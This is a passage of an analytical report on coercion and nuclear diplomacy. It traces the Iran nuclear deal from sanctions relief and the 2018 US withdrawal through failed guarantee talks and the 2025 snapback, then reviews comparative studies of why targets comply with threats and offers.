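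It is harder to credit the threat of bombing with Iran's agreement to limit enrichment. Israel and the United States had made that threat for years while Iran added centrifuges and built a plant inside a mountain. The threat may have worked indirectly, by persuading other governments to accept costly sanctions as an alternative to war. Historians have recordings of Saddam's private meetings but nothing similar for Khamenei, so they can only guess how much he feared an attack.

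### End dates, missiles and regional policy

Critics objected most strongly to the end dates, arguing that Iran could wait out the limits, collect the sanctions relief, and emerge with a larger program and international approval. The breakout calculation partly supports this argument. After January 2031, Iran could have rebuilt a large stockpile, which would have cut breakout time to about three months even with only 5,060 old centrifuges.

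Sullivan replied, in remarks summarized by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), that the ban on Iran making a nuclear weapon never expires. That is true, but Iran had already accepted such a ban when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the year of warning if it broke its word would still expire. A better defense is that Iran was unlikely to accept a permanently lower status than other treaty members, and that neither bombing nor sanctions offered a surer way to gain 15 years.

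Another complaint was that the deal did not limit Iran's missiles. A 2010 Security Council resolution had forbidden Iran to work on missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons. The resolution that accompanied the deal instead "called upon" Iran to avoid work, for up to eight years, on missiles designed to be capable of carrying them. Israel and several Arab governments also worried about Iran's support for armed groups abroad, which sanctions relief might help finance.

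Burns answered that nobody in the administration had expected Iran's behavior in the region to change overnight. He thought limits on the nuclear program were valuable on their own, and that the United States should push back against Iran's regional actions separately. A demand for nuclear limits alone was easier for Iran to accept, and it was evidence that U.S. aims were limited. But it left other disputes unresolved, and these could lead to new sanctions or an attack even if Iran kept every nuclear promise.

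In June 2016, Burns said it would make no sense for a new president to walk away from the agreement, because the United States would be doing so alone. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018.

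## Iran, 2016–2025: US withdrawal and the search for a guarantee

Iran could sell its oil freely again from January 2016, but most large banks still refused its business. Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran kept to the nuclear limits. When President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021, Iran wanted to know what would stop his successor from withdrawing again.

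### Legal relief and cautious banks

Oil recovered quickly, and Iran's economy grew by more than 12 percent in the year to March 2017, but the non-oil economy grew by only about 3 percent. The later figures in this table come from *The Iran Nuclear Deal at Six* (2022), by the conflict research organization Crisis Group.

| Measure | 2015 | Before US sanctions returned in 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
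| Oil exports, barrels a day | 1 to 1.5 million | 2.5 million | 400,000 |
| Trade with the EU | About €8 billion | Over €20 billion (2017) | €4.7 billion |

A European bank could now legally lend to an Iranian company, but it risked penalties if the borrower turned out to belong to the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with businesses across Iran's economy. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion for handling payments for Iran and other countries under American sanctions. Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London in May 2016 to encourage legal trade. HSBC's chief legal officer, who had once run sanctions policy at the US Treasury, replied publicly that the bank did not intend to do any new business involving Iran. Iran had also failed to adopt the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing that foreign banks expected.

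Rouhani said in 2016 that Iran needed $30 billion to $50 billion of foreign investment a year. It received about $5 billion in 2017. The largest contracts mostly remained on paper:

- Boeing agreed to sell Iran Air 80 aircraft, with a list price of $16.6 billion, and delivered none.
- Airbus agreed to sell it about 100 and delivered three.
- The French company Total signed a $4.8 billion gas project in July 2017 and had spent less than €40 million on it by the following May.

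The United States had lifted the sanctions it promised to lift, but no government could order banks to lend. Iran had expected trade and investment in return for limiting its nuclear program, and its leaders complained from the first year that they were receiving too little.

### Trump's reasons for leaving

The IAEA had reported ten times by May 2018 that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Iran twice exceeded the limit on heavy water in 2016, by less than a ton each time, and shipped out the excess. The Trump administration certified Iran's compliance to Congress in April and July 2017. Trump withheld certification that October, arguing that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up, and demanded that Congress and the Europeans fix the deal.

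Trump announced the withdrawal on May 8, 2018. In *Remarks on the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2018), he objected to the deal's end dates, its inspection rules, and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles and support for armed groups. He also cited Iranian nuclear documents that Israel had just made public, which he said proved that Iran had lied about its peaceful intentions. He argued that Iran could reach the verge of a bomb "even if Iran fully complies," but did not accuse it of exceeding the deal's limits.

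In the same speech, Trump said, "When I make promises, I keep them," and mentioned that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo was on his way to North Korea to prepare for the summit with Kim. Trump meant that he carried out his threats, but Kim's government could also see that an American president had just canceled his predecessor's agreement with a country that inspectors said was complying.

### Pompeo's twelve demands

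On May 21, Pompeo set out twelve demands for a new agreement in a speech reproduced in The Iran Primer's *Pompeo Issues Demands for New Iran Deal*. The demands fall into four groups.

| Subject | What Iran had to do |
|---|---|
| Nuclear program (3 demands) | Account for its past weapons work; stop enrichment, close its heavy-water reactor and never reprocess; give inspectors access to every site in the country |
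| Missiles (1) | Stop spreading ballistic missiles and developing nuclear-capable ones |
| Prisoners (1) | Release American and allied citizens |
| The region (7) | End support for Hezbollah, Hamas, the Houthis, the Taliban and other armed groups; leave Syria; let Iraq disarm its Shia militias; stop threatening its neighbors |

Pompeo offered more than Obama had. If Iran met the demands, the United States would end the main parts of all its sanctions, restore diplomatic and commercial relations, and let Iran have advanced technology. He said he would prefer a treaty, so that the agreement would outlast the administration. But relief would come only after "tangible, demonstrated, and sustained shifts" in Iran's policies. Wolfsthal and Smith (2018), in *Pompeo’s Iran Plan Is a Pipe Dream*, called the speech a long wish list from an administration without a plan.

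Pompeo defended the list as a return to what most governments had wanted before 2015. He had a point on enrichment, since the Security Council had demanded in 2006 that Iran suspend it. The other demands changed the bargain more. Under the 2015 deal, Iran could get sanctions relief by accepting nuclear limits alone. Now it would face full American sanctions whether or not it kept those limits. Saddam had seen his choice in much the same way in the 1990s.

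The longer list also made Iran less likely to receive the larger reward. Inspectors can count centrifuges, but there is no agreed measure of when a country has stopped threatening its neighbors, so Washington could always have judged the last demand unmet. The list also left Iran to guess whether the United States wanted regime change. Pompeo said that the Iranian people would "get to make a choice about their leadership," and the new national security adviser, John Bolton, had publicly called for the government's overthrow. A year later, Trump said that he was not seeking regime change and wanted only to keep Iran from having nuclear weapons.

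### Why Europe could not replace the relief

Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal. In August 2018, they and the EU promised to preserve Iran's financial channels and its oil and gas exports. The EU also forbade European companies to obey the renewed American sanctions.

The companies obeyed the US sanctions anyway. Total explained that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing and that it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. It could not risk these for one Iranian gas field, so it left in August 2018. Secondary sanctions could work without the consent of allied governments because their companies needed the American market. European purchases of Iranian oil ended in May 2019, when Washington canceled the last waivers. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from more than €18 billion in 2018 to €5 billion in 2019.

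In January 2019, the three governments founded a company called INSTEX to let firms trade with Iran without sending money into or out of the country. Suppose a German company sells medicine to a hospital in Tehran, and an Italian company buys pistachios from an Iranian farm. INSTEX would have the Italian buyer pay the German seller, and a partner company in Tehran would have the hospital pay the farm.

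The method works only if the trade in each direction is roughly equal. Once Europe stopped buying oil, it sold Iran far more than it bought, and INSTEX had no supply of euros to cover the difference. INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000, in March 2020.

The shareholders closed the company in March 2023. The UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023) blames Iran for blocking every later transaction for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman answered in the Financial Tribune, a Tehran newspaper, that Europe was covering up its failure to become financially independent of the United States. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down*, whose author helped propose the idea in 2018, faults Iran for not cooperating but mostly blames European governments for investing very little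 in INSTEX. Iran's obstruction probably deprived it of some medicine. But even if Iran had cooperated, it could not have used INSTEX to sell oil, the trade it most needed to replace.

### From 3.67 to 60 percent

Iran kept to the deal's limits for a year after the American withdrawal. In May 2019, it announced that it would start exceeding them in steps unless Europe delivered some relief. It called the steps reversible and argued that the deal allowed a party to stop meeting its commitments if others had stopped meeting theirs.

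| Date | Iran's step | Limit in the deal |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passes 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and enriches to about 4.5 percent | 300 kg, 3.67 percent |
| September 2019 | Expands work with advanced centrifuges | Small-scale testing |
| November 2019 | Enriches at Fordow | None there until 2031 |
| January 2020 | Drops all limits on the number of centrifuges | 5,060 |
| January 2021 | Enriches to 20 percent at Fordow | 3.67 percent |
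| February 2021 | Stops applying the Additional Protocol and makes uranium metal | Broad inspections, no uranium metal |
| April 2021 | Enriches to 60 percent at Natanz | 3.67 percent |

By November 2021, Iran had 2,490 kilograms of enriched uranium, about twelve times the limit, counting only the weight of the uranium itself. Only 17.7 kilograms had reached 60 percent, but this mattered most because, according to Crisis Group, 99 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade is already done at that level. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of 60 percent uranium in June 2025, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

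Sanctions were only part of the reason for the two largest jumps in enrichment. Iran's parliament passed a law ordering enrichment to 20 percent within days of the killing of the country's leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020. Iran announced 60 percent enrichment right after an explosion destroyed thousands of centrifuges at Natanz in April 2021. It blamed both attacks on Israel, which the deal did not bind.

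### Whether leaving was right

The best argument for withdrawal is that the deal's limits would expire. Obama himself had acknowledged, according to Iran Watch's *The Iran Deal*, that breakout time would eventually fall almost to zero. On this view, Washington would have to confront Iran eventually, and 2018 was a better time than 2031, when Iran would have been richer and European companies with factories there would have resisted new sanctions. Doubts about Iran's honesty also had some basis, since the documents Israel seized helped lead inspectors to traces of uranium at undeclared sites.

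The sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by more than four-fifths, and its economy shrank for two years. Defenders of the withdrawal can also point out that Iran enriched uranium to 20 and 60 percent only after Trump lost the 2020 election, when its oil sales to China were recovering and it expected a softer US president.

But the pressure produced no new deal. Under the old one, Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for one bomb. Crisis Group's *Is Restoring the Iran Nuclear Deal Still Possible?* (2022) put this breakout time at four days in September 2022, although Western governments still spoke of a few weeks. By mid-2024, according to Arms Control Association's *Rethinking U.S. Nuclear Diplomacy With Iran for 2025*, Iran could have made enough for five bombs in about three weeks. Iran's allies did not become less aggressive either. A State Department spokesman in the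 Biden administration, which had its own reasons to criticize Trump, said that attacks by Iran-backed groups rose by 400 percent between 2019 and 2020.

On the nuclear question, the evidence weighs against Trump's case for withdrawal. He warned that the deal would let Iran reach the brink of a bomb when the limits expired, but Iran reached it after he withdrew, about eight years before they were due to expire. Nobody can know whether Iran would have kept the limits until 2031, but it kept them for more than three years, including a year after the United States left.

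### How to bind the next president

Talks on restoring the deal began in Vienna in April 2021. Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, so European diplomats carried messages between two hotels. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said, "The US must give a guarantee" (Al-Monitor, *Iran wants 'guarantee' US will not leave nuclear deal again*, 2021). Biden promised the United States would stay in the deal as long as Iran complied, but he could make that promise only for his own term, which ended in January 2025. Republican candidates were already promising to withdraw again.

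A Republican senator told Iran that only a treaty could provide the guarantee it wanted, but Biden had no hope of getting the 67 Senate votes a treaty required. Even a treaty would have been less secure than it seemed. The Carnegie Endowment had pointed out in 2018 that presidents can leave treaties without asking Congress, as Jimmy Carter did with Taiwan in 1978 and George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2001. Congress could have given Iran more security by repealing the sanctions laws, because a president cannot withdraw from a law. But a later president could still have used emergency powers to impose new sanctions by executive order.

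Iran's foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, suggested a weaker substitute. According to Crisis Group, he said that Iranians could not accept a head of state's word as a guarantee, but that Congress could at least issue a political statement of commitment. Such a statement would not have been binding, and Congress was unwilling to make one. In May 2022, the Senate voted 62 to 33 against removing the Revolutionary Guards from the US list of terrorist organizations, a concession Iran was seeking at the time.

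Another idea was to make the deal legally binding through the Security Council. JINSA's *Iran’s Latest Ploy for New Nuclear Deal Is Doomed* objected that this would make a mockery of the Senate's constitutional role. A binding deal would also have been hard to enforce, because the United States could veto any action against itself.

Since the law offered so little, negotiators looked for ways to make a second withdrawal less damaging to Iran. The United States agreed to give foreign companies longer than the usual 90 to 180 days to wind down their business if sanctions returned. This would have helped an oil trader, who can complete a sale quickly, more than an investor. A company that invested $100 million in a factory earning $20 million a year, for example, could still have lost money. Under the draft timetable, a deal concluded in September 2022 would have brought the main relief in mid-December,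 about two years before the next inauguration. If sanctions had returned then, the company would have earned $40 million, and about $50 million by the end of a 180-day wind-down. Even with two years to wind down, it would have lost $20 million. An Iranian negotiator told Crisis Group, "Without economic guarantees that outlast Biden's presidency, no one will invest in Iran."

Iran was also said to want money held by a third party, which it would receive if American sanctions returned, making withdrawal costly for the United States. In Mosaic's *Congress Can Stop a Disastrous Nuclear Deal with Iran. Here’s How* (2022), Gabriel Noronha, a critic of the talks, objected that the United States would be insuring Iran against sanctions that Iran's own conduct might provoke. Biden was reluctant to defend even ordinary sanctions relief before an election, so he was unlikely to ask for such a fund.

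Keeping its centrifuges was the only guarantee that Iran could enforce by itself. According to America First Policy Institute's *What's in the Draft Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2022), the draft would have let Iran put most of its advanced machines in storage without destroying them or sending any abroad. Iran could then reinstall them if the United States left the deal. Critics disliked this because Iran could also reinstall them if it simply changed its mind. The stored machines were not a strong deterrent either. The older centrifuges that Iran stored under the 2015 deal had not stopped Trump from withdrawing. Reinstalling advanced ones would have been a more serious threat, but carrying it out might have brought an attack, and machines in storage could not reassure foreign investors.

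### Why the talks failed

By March 2022, the negotiators had a nearly complete text. Russia, which had just invaded Ukraine, then demanded that its trade with Iran be exempt from Western sanctions. It soon dropped the demand, but the talks had lost momentum. In August, a senior EU official said that the text contained "quite substantial guarantees" and that Iran seemed satisfied (The Times of Israel, *Top EU official notes progress in renewed Iran talks*, 2022). Days later, Iran asked for more. The EU's foreign policy chief thought the request reasonable, but the White House said that gaps remained (Davenport, *Iran Nuclear Deal Negotiations Reach Final Stage*, 2022). By September, the two sides' positions were moving apart.

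The lack of a guarantee was one of several obstacles. Iran also insisted that the IAEA close its investigation of the undeclared sites regardless of what it found, which the agency could not accept. Western officials said Iran's chief negotiator spent nearly three-quarters of one round of talks in June on the investigation.

The two governments also came close to promising not to target each other's current or former officials. In March, the United States offered to take the Guards off the terrorism list in exchange for this mutual promise. American forces had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020, and Iranian officials feared that the listing would make it easier to kill others. Iran's negotiators seemed ready to agree, but backed out after returning to Tehran. A European official explained that the promise might become public, and that Iran's leaders could not be seen giving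 up revenge for Soleimani.

Iran may have overestimated the value of a guarantee. One economist calculated that sanctions relief lasting only until 2025 would still have left Iran better off than no deal. But its leaders had criticized Rouhani for trusting the Americans and did not want to repeat what they saw as his mistake. Iranian support for the 2015 deal had fallen from 71 percent in January 2016 to 47 percent, according to polls reported by the Arms Control Association. High oil prices made waiting easier, as did doubts about the threat of force. One Iranian official said that Israel could not attack and the United States would not. In terms of the earlier model, Iran discounted the reward heavily and saw little danger in refusing.

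Iran's worry about the next president proved correct when Trump won the 2024 election and restored his policy of maximum pressure in February 2025. When talks resumed that April, Iran proposed that Congress approve any new agreement so that a president could not cancel it by executive order, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges for Nuclear Talks* (2025).

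### Snapback and the end of the deal

The Trump administration had tried to trigger snapback itself in August 2020, but nearly every other member of the Security Council replied that the United States had lost that right when it left the deal. The Europeans still had the right, and had started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 without taking the matter to the Council. In October 2023, they kept in place further sanctions they were due to lift, citing what the German Foreign Office's *JCPoA* (2023) calls Iran's "consistent and severe non-compliance" since 2019.

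Britain, France and Germany would lose their power to restore UN sanctions on October 18, 2025, so they had to use the threat before then. They offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran returned to talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Iran had restricted inspections after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June, and it did not meet the conditions.

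Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on August 28. On September 9, Iran agreed with the IAEA on a way to resume inspections, but the Europeans wanted action. The Council voted on September 19 on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favor, five short of the nine needed, so no Western government had to use its veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four votes.

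The sanctions returned at the end of September 27, Greenwich Mean Time. Iran said that its new arrangement with the IAEA no longer applied, and Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions. On October 18, the deal reached its expiry date, and Iran declared that all its restrictions had ended.

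## Comparative studies, 2010–2025: what makes targets comply

In the cases of North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran, threats, offers and leaders often changed at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell why a government complied or refused. Political scientists have tried to get around this by comparing more cases and running experiments. They have fairly good evidence that strong states' threats often fail and that targets care about what will happen after they comply, but weaker evidence on whether offers help.

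### How often military threats work

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 episodes in which one state demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. The demand had to be explicit and concern a material change, such as giving up territory or admitting weapons inspectors. Sechser left out threats between states already at war. He kept threats that may have been insincere, because a target often cannot tell at the time.

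Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41 percent. The rate varied with the coercer's strength and behavior.

| Coercer | Episodes | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |
| Mobilized troops or otherwise showed force | 162 | 50% |
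| Made no show of force | 48 | 13% |

Threats from stronger states failed more often, even though such states should be more frightening. However, Sechser compared one factor at a time, so these differences in success rates do not measure the effect of power. Weak states probably threaten war only when they have good reason to expect success, while strong states can take the risk when the odds are poor. The comparison between nuclear-armed and other states also rests on only six successes. *Standoffs*, another analysis of more than 200 such threats, concludes more cautiously that nuclear-armed states do no better than others.

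### Why strong states might fail

Sechser (2010) argued in *Goliath's Curse* that a target worries about its reputation because, if it gives in, the coercer may conclude that it is easy to coerce and make further demands. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser models this with two rounds of demands and a coercer that does not know whether the target is "tough" or "weak" (war would hurt a weak target more).

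To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose the two states dispute something worth 100, the coercer has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over it, and war would inflict losses worth 20 on a weak target and 5 on a tough one. A weak target can expect 40 − 20 = 20 from fighting, so in a single dispute it will give up as much as 80 to avoid war. A tough target can expect 35 and will give up no more than 65.

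Now suppose that a second dispute may follow. A weak target that accepts a high demand reveals its weakness, and the coercer will demand 80 the next time. If it fights, it looks tough, and the coercer will demand only 65. Fighting today therefore saves the target 15 in the second dispute. If the target values that saving at 9 today, because the second dispute is distant and may never happen, it will now give up only 71 in the first.

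A believable promise to make no second demand would remove this reason to fight, and the target would again give up as much as 80. *Goliath's Curse* also suggests side payments or smaller demands. In the example, a payment of 9 would win the same concession of 80 but leave the coercer with 71, so the coercer would gain more from the promise if the target believed it.

In the model, strong states can also fail because they demand more. If war would cost the coercer 10, it will risk a high demand when it thinks the chance of facing a tough target is below 50 percent. Suppose the coercer grows stronger, so that war costs it only 5 and costs either kind of target 50 percent more than before. It will now risk a high demand when that chance is below about 64 percent. More of its threats will fail, but it may still gain more on average than a cautious, weaker state.

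A coercer should make its promises more credible if targets fear a second demand, and ask for less if it is demanding too much. *Coercion, Survival, and War* also attributes failed coercion to the size of demands, some so severe that compliance would endanger the target's survival. Demands to remove leaders appear in 23 of Sechser's 210 episodes. His data cannot establish which explanation matters most, because they record targets' actions but not their beliefs. They also do not show whether the coercer offered anything in return.

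### Rewards and punishments in three nuclear cases

Reardon studied offers directly in his 2010 comparison of North Korea, Libya and South Korea. He expected rewards and punishments to work through domestic politics, by strengthening or weakening the factions that favored compliance. He compared American policies toward each country over time, which holds more background conditions constant than comparing different countries.

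Reardon used South Korea to examine whether an ally would respond differently from an adversary. In the 1970s, the United States threatened to reduce its cooperation with South Korea, eventually calling the whole relationship into question. South Korea dropped its deals for sensitive nuclear technology but secretly continued a slower program. Reardon found some evidence that the program revived while Jimmy Carter was president. In his account, it ended after the Reagan administration accepted South Korea's military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, and gave him security guarantees in exchange for nuclear restraint.

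Reardon concluded that rewards had worked in all three countries, but threats and sanctions had worked only in South Korea. An ally like South Korea has more to lose from a break with Washington than an adversary does, and less reason to think Washington wants to destroy it.

He described the study as a test of whether his theory was plausible, and three cases could not show much more than that. His evidence was weakest on the decisions inside the three governments, where he expected rewards and punishments to take effect. He also defined rewards broadly, including security assurances and American acceptance of a government as well as trade and aid. Acceptance was part of the bargain in both South Korea and Libya, so reassurance may partly explain his finding that rewards worked.

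### Ten policies and the size of nuclear programs

In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Ariel Petrovics statistically compared ten policies toward states with weapons programs between 1945 and 2012. For each country and year, Petrovics recorded which policies the country faced and whether it expanded or reduced its enrichment and reprocessing facilities the following year. This measure captures partial steps, such as Iran's temporary freeze in 2003, that a count of states with bombs would miss.

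The table gives the share of country-years followed by each kind of change, for six of the policies.

| Policy | Reduced: with policy | Reduced: without | Expanded: with policy | Expanded: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 12% | 5% | 15% | 14% |
| Limited defense agreement | 14% | 6% | 14% | 15% |
| Foreign aid | 6% | 9% | 13% | 16% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 6% | 9% | 16% | 14% |
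| Explicit military threat | 8% | 8% | 23% | 14% |
| Militarized dispute | 9% | 6% | 16% | 10% |

Petrovics concludes that lasting cooperation works best and that coercion often backfires. The evidence for cooperation agreements is stronger than the evidence against threats. When Petrovics analyzed the policies together, nuclear cooperation agreements were still associated with about 80 percent higher odds of a reduction, but the associations for sanctions, military threats, aid and limited defense agreements were no longer distinguishable from chance. The data contain only 26 country-years with an explicit military threat, six of which preceded an expansion.

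Militarized disputes, which include the use of force, were associated with nearly twice the odds of an expansion and almost three times the odds of a reduction. Part of the association with reductions may reflect physical destruction, since bombing a plant removes it from the count whether or not the government has changed its mind.

The makeup of the sample is a more serious problem. It contains 77 reductions, and the paper's country totals imply that at least 32 took place in the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Those five already had large arsenals or were building them. An American plant closure counts the same as a Libyan one, though it offers little evidence about how to persuade a government to give up its first bomb.

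Petrovics also did not test whether offers from a rival work, and left that question for later research. Countries tend to sign nuclear agreements with governments they already get along with, so the average result may not apply to an offer from an enemy that is also threatening to attack. Petrovics nevertheless used the averages to estimate that a cooperative package in 2005 would have raised the odds of a reduction by more than 40 percent in Iran and by 25 percent in North Korea. Reardon's accounts of North Korea and Libya are closer to the case of an offer from a rival, but they cover only two countries.

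### An experiment on power and restraint

Unlike the studies above, a survey experiment by Cebul and colleagues measured whether a target believed the coercer's promises. They ran it in March 2018 with a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents imagined advising the US government in 2025. China was demanding that the United States recognize Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader said he looked forward to peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if Washington refused. Experts in the story explained that this meant provocations against nearby American forces.

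The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others read that the United States did. Some read that China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over a different group of islands, and others read that China had pressed Vietnam for further concessions after that agreement.

Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge American forces if the United States refused and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also rated, on a four-point scale, how firmly the United States should resist. The table shows the average change in points.

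| Change in the story | Belief in the threat | Belief in the assurance | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is the stronger side | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | About 0 | +0.34 | −0.29 |

As the researchers had predicted, power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less so. But the threat gained about twice as much credibility as the assurance lost, and respondents became more willing to give in. In the earlier compliance model, p, the chance of attack after defiance, rose more than q, the chance of attack after compliance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that power damages assurances, but it does not show that power makes coercion fail.

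Cebul and colleagues point out that their typical respondent thought China about as likely as not to carry out its threat, so greater power could still make the threat much more believable. Another aircraft carrier would do less to convince a target that already expects an attack if it refuses, and might weaken the assurance more than it strengthens the threat. The study did not test this situation, though it is closer to that of a small state facing the United States.

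A record of restraint made the assurance more believable without weakening the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist.

All these effects are modest. China's treatment of Vietnam explained about 2 percent of the variation in how much respondents believed its assurance. The respondents were ordinary citizens of a superpower, considering a demand over islands that another country administered. A ruler who must disarm while facing a stronger enemy has much more to fear from a broken promise. The experiment included no inducement, so it cannot show whether one would have changed how much respondents believed the assurance.

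### Why a coercer might punish a target that complied

Many models of coercion assume that a coercer will stop once it gets what it wants, because punishment is costly. Pauly challenges this assumption in a 2024 article, *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, and in the book that followed in 2025. He argues that targets have several good reasons to fear punishment after they comply.

The coercer may be lying. It may already have decided on war and be using negotiations as cover, as Japan did with the United States in 1941. It may also want to weaken an enemy further or make an example of it. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger wanted to show others "that it is we who define the hazards," so he called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release.

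A sincere coercer can also punish a target that has complied. If it has tied several disputes to the same punishment, a concession on one brings the target no relief. Pauly's main example is South Africa, which secretly built nuclear weapons while other countries were pressing it to end apartheid. Government records show that its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. The Reagan administration tried to separate the two disputes in the mid-1980s, but Congress then passed broad sanctions over apartheid. Pauly recommends giving each demand its own punishment, so that the target gains something by meeting any one of them.

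Allies or domestic rivals may also punish the target on their own. In 1757, a French general let the British garrison of Fort William Henry leave after it surrendered, but France's Native allies, who had expected plunder as their pay, attacked the departing column. Today, a legislature may play a similar role. In 2017, Congress restricted the president's power to lift some sanctions on Russia. A coercer can restrain such actors or keep them out of the negotiations. A large coalition makes a threat more severe but also adds governments that may want to continue the punishment.

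A target may also fear that admitting to a secret program will reveal that it was larger than anyone suspected, and so lead the coercer to make new demands or attack. The coercer can reduce this fear by sharing what it already knows, as American and British officials did when they presented Libya with their evidence about its centrifuge purchases.

Pauly argues that the target can also learn something about the coercer's intentions from these steps. Separating demands uses up political capital, and restraining a hostile ally can require sacrifices, which a government planning to attack anyway has less reason to make. In Pauly's view, compliance is a gamble, and a target will accept a greater risk of betrayal to avoid a worse punishment, so the steps do not have to remove all doubt.

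He also distinguishes the fear of immediate punishment from the fear that the coercer will break its word years later. A target has little reason to comply if it expects sanctions to continue right afterward, but if it expects a few years of relief, it may accept the deal even though a later government could cancel it.

### How Pauly tested the argument

Pauly counts 34 states as having pursued nuclear weapons. Fourteen of them faced threats of sanctions or force over their programs, in 21 separate attempts at coercion. The target made some concession in 15 attempts, or 71 percent. Pauly contrasts this with an average success rate of about 35 percent for coercion in other areas, but the comparison favors the nuclear cases because he counts any nuclear concession, even a partial or temporary one, and includes threats of sanctions. Sechser's 41 percent covers only full compliance with military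 threats.

The 15 successes are also a mixed group. Four involve West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on American protection. Three involve Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which had inherited Soviet weapons and had just become independent. Another is South Africa from 1989, although Pauly himself says it dismantled its bombs because the white government refused to leave them to a Black-majority one. The list of cases is useful, but the total is not a good estimate of how often coercion works on an enemy.

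Pauly used the count only to choose cases. He examined South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran because each had a serious weapons program, came under pressure to end it, and left some evidence of what its leaders were thinking. The United States was a main coercer in all four. He compared each government over time to see what had changed when it finally conceded.

For selected years, he rated how credible the target found the threat and the assurance, using low, medium or high. He preferred to rely on the target's leaders' own words, and checked these against changes in the coercer's strategy. It would have counted against his argument if a government had conceded after the threat became more credible but the assurance did not.

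By this test, he finds that concessions usually came after the assurance became more credible. The evidence is strongest for Iraq and South Africa, whose internal records he could use, and weaker for Libya and Iran, where he relied more on negotiators' recollections. The three-level rating also leaves room for judgment, and a researcher who knows when a government conceded may be more likely to see reassurance just beforehand.

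Two episodes do not fit well with the claim that threats need assurances to work. Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had little reason to believe that doing so would save him. Iran cut back its work on nuclear weapons in 2003, after the invasion of Iraq, although nobody had tried to reassure it. Pauly replies that Iran conceded only in part, moving some of the work into more deniable forms, and that a severe enough threat can succeed with less assurance.

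This reply is consistent with the compliance model. If an attack would do the target 200 units of harm instead of 100, the target needs to see a gap of just over 0.2 between p and q before it complies, instead of 0.4. But the reply also makes Pauly's argument harder to disprove. Unless he can say in advance how much assurance a given threat requires, he can attribute almost any concession to either the assurance or the severity of the threat.

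### Whether a carrot can reassure

Pauly separates assurances from "carrots" because they address different problems. Saddam came to believe that sanctions would continue whatever he did. A gift of wheat or medicine would have made compliance slightly more attractive without changing that belief. Pauly also criticizes Sechser's proposal of side payments because a bribe does not remove the cause of the target's suspicion.

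Petrovics disagrees, arguing that a nuclear cooperation agreement gives a country energy and signals that the other side is friendlier than the country had thought. If so, a long commitment should work better than a one-time payment of the same value. The raw figures fit this prediction, since reductions were more common after cooperation agreements and less common after foreign aid. But aid had no clear effect once Petrovics accounted for the other policies. The friendliness may also have come first and led to the agreement.

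The case histories partly support both sides. North Korea received fuel oil for eight years and still asked for a nonaggression pact, so regular benefits don't necessarily remove the fear of attack. Libya's leaders wanted assurances about their survival before disclosing their program, and most of the economic rewards came later. Pauly himself uses the American concession on enrichment to show that an offer can reassure, although Iran also wanted enrichment for its own sake.

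Pauly's distinction is therefore sound, but a single offer can serve both purposes. The evidence that benefits can leave a government's fear of attack in place is stronger than the evidence that they can remove it. None of these studies isolates a case in which a benefit alone convinced a government that it would not be attacked.

### Few cases, hard cases and mixed policies

The studies share cases and data, so they are not fully independent evidence. Reardon and Pauly both rely on Libya, and the three countries Reardon examined also appear in Petrovics's data. Petrovics's measure of military threats comes from Sechser. When these scholars reach the same conclusions, it is partly because they interpret the same few events in the same way.

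The cases are also unusual. A government that would drop its program after private pressure from an ally may never face a public threat. The governments that are threatened publicly are often the most determined, which makes coercion look less effective than it is. But coercers may avoid threatening a state they expect to refuse, which would make coercion look more effective than it is. Researchers cannot easily tell which bias is larger.

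Broken assurances are hard to count for a similar reason. A target that expects betrayal usually refuses, so there is no bargain to break. Even if coercers seldom punished states that had complied, this might mean only that targets had refused to bargain with the coercers most likely to punish them.

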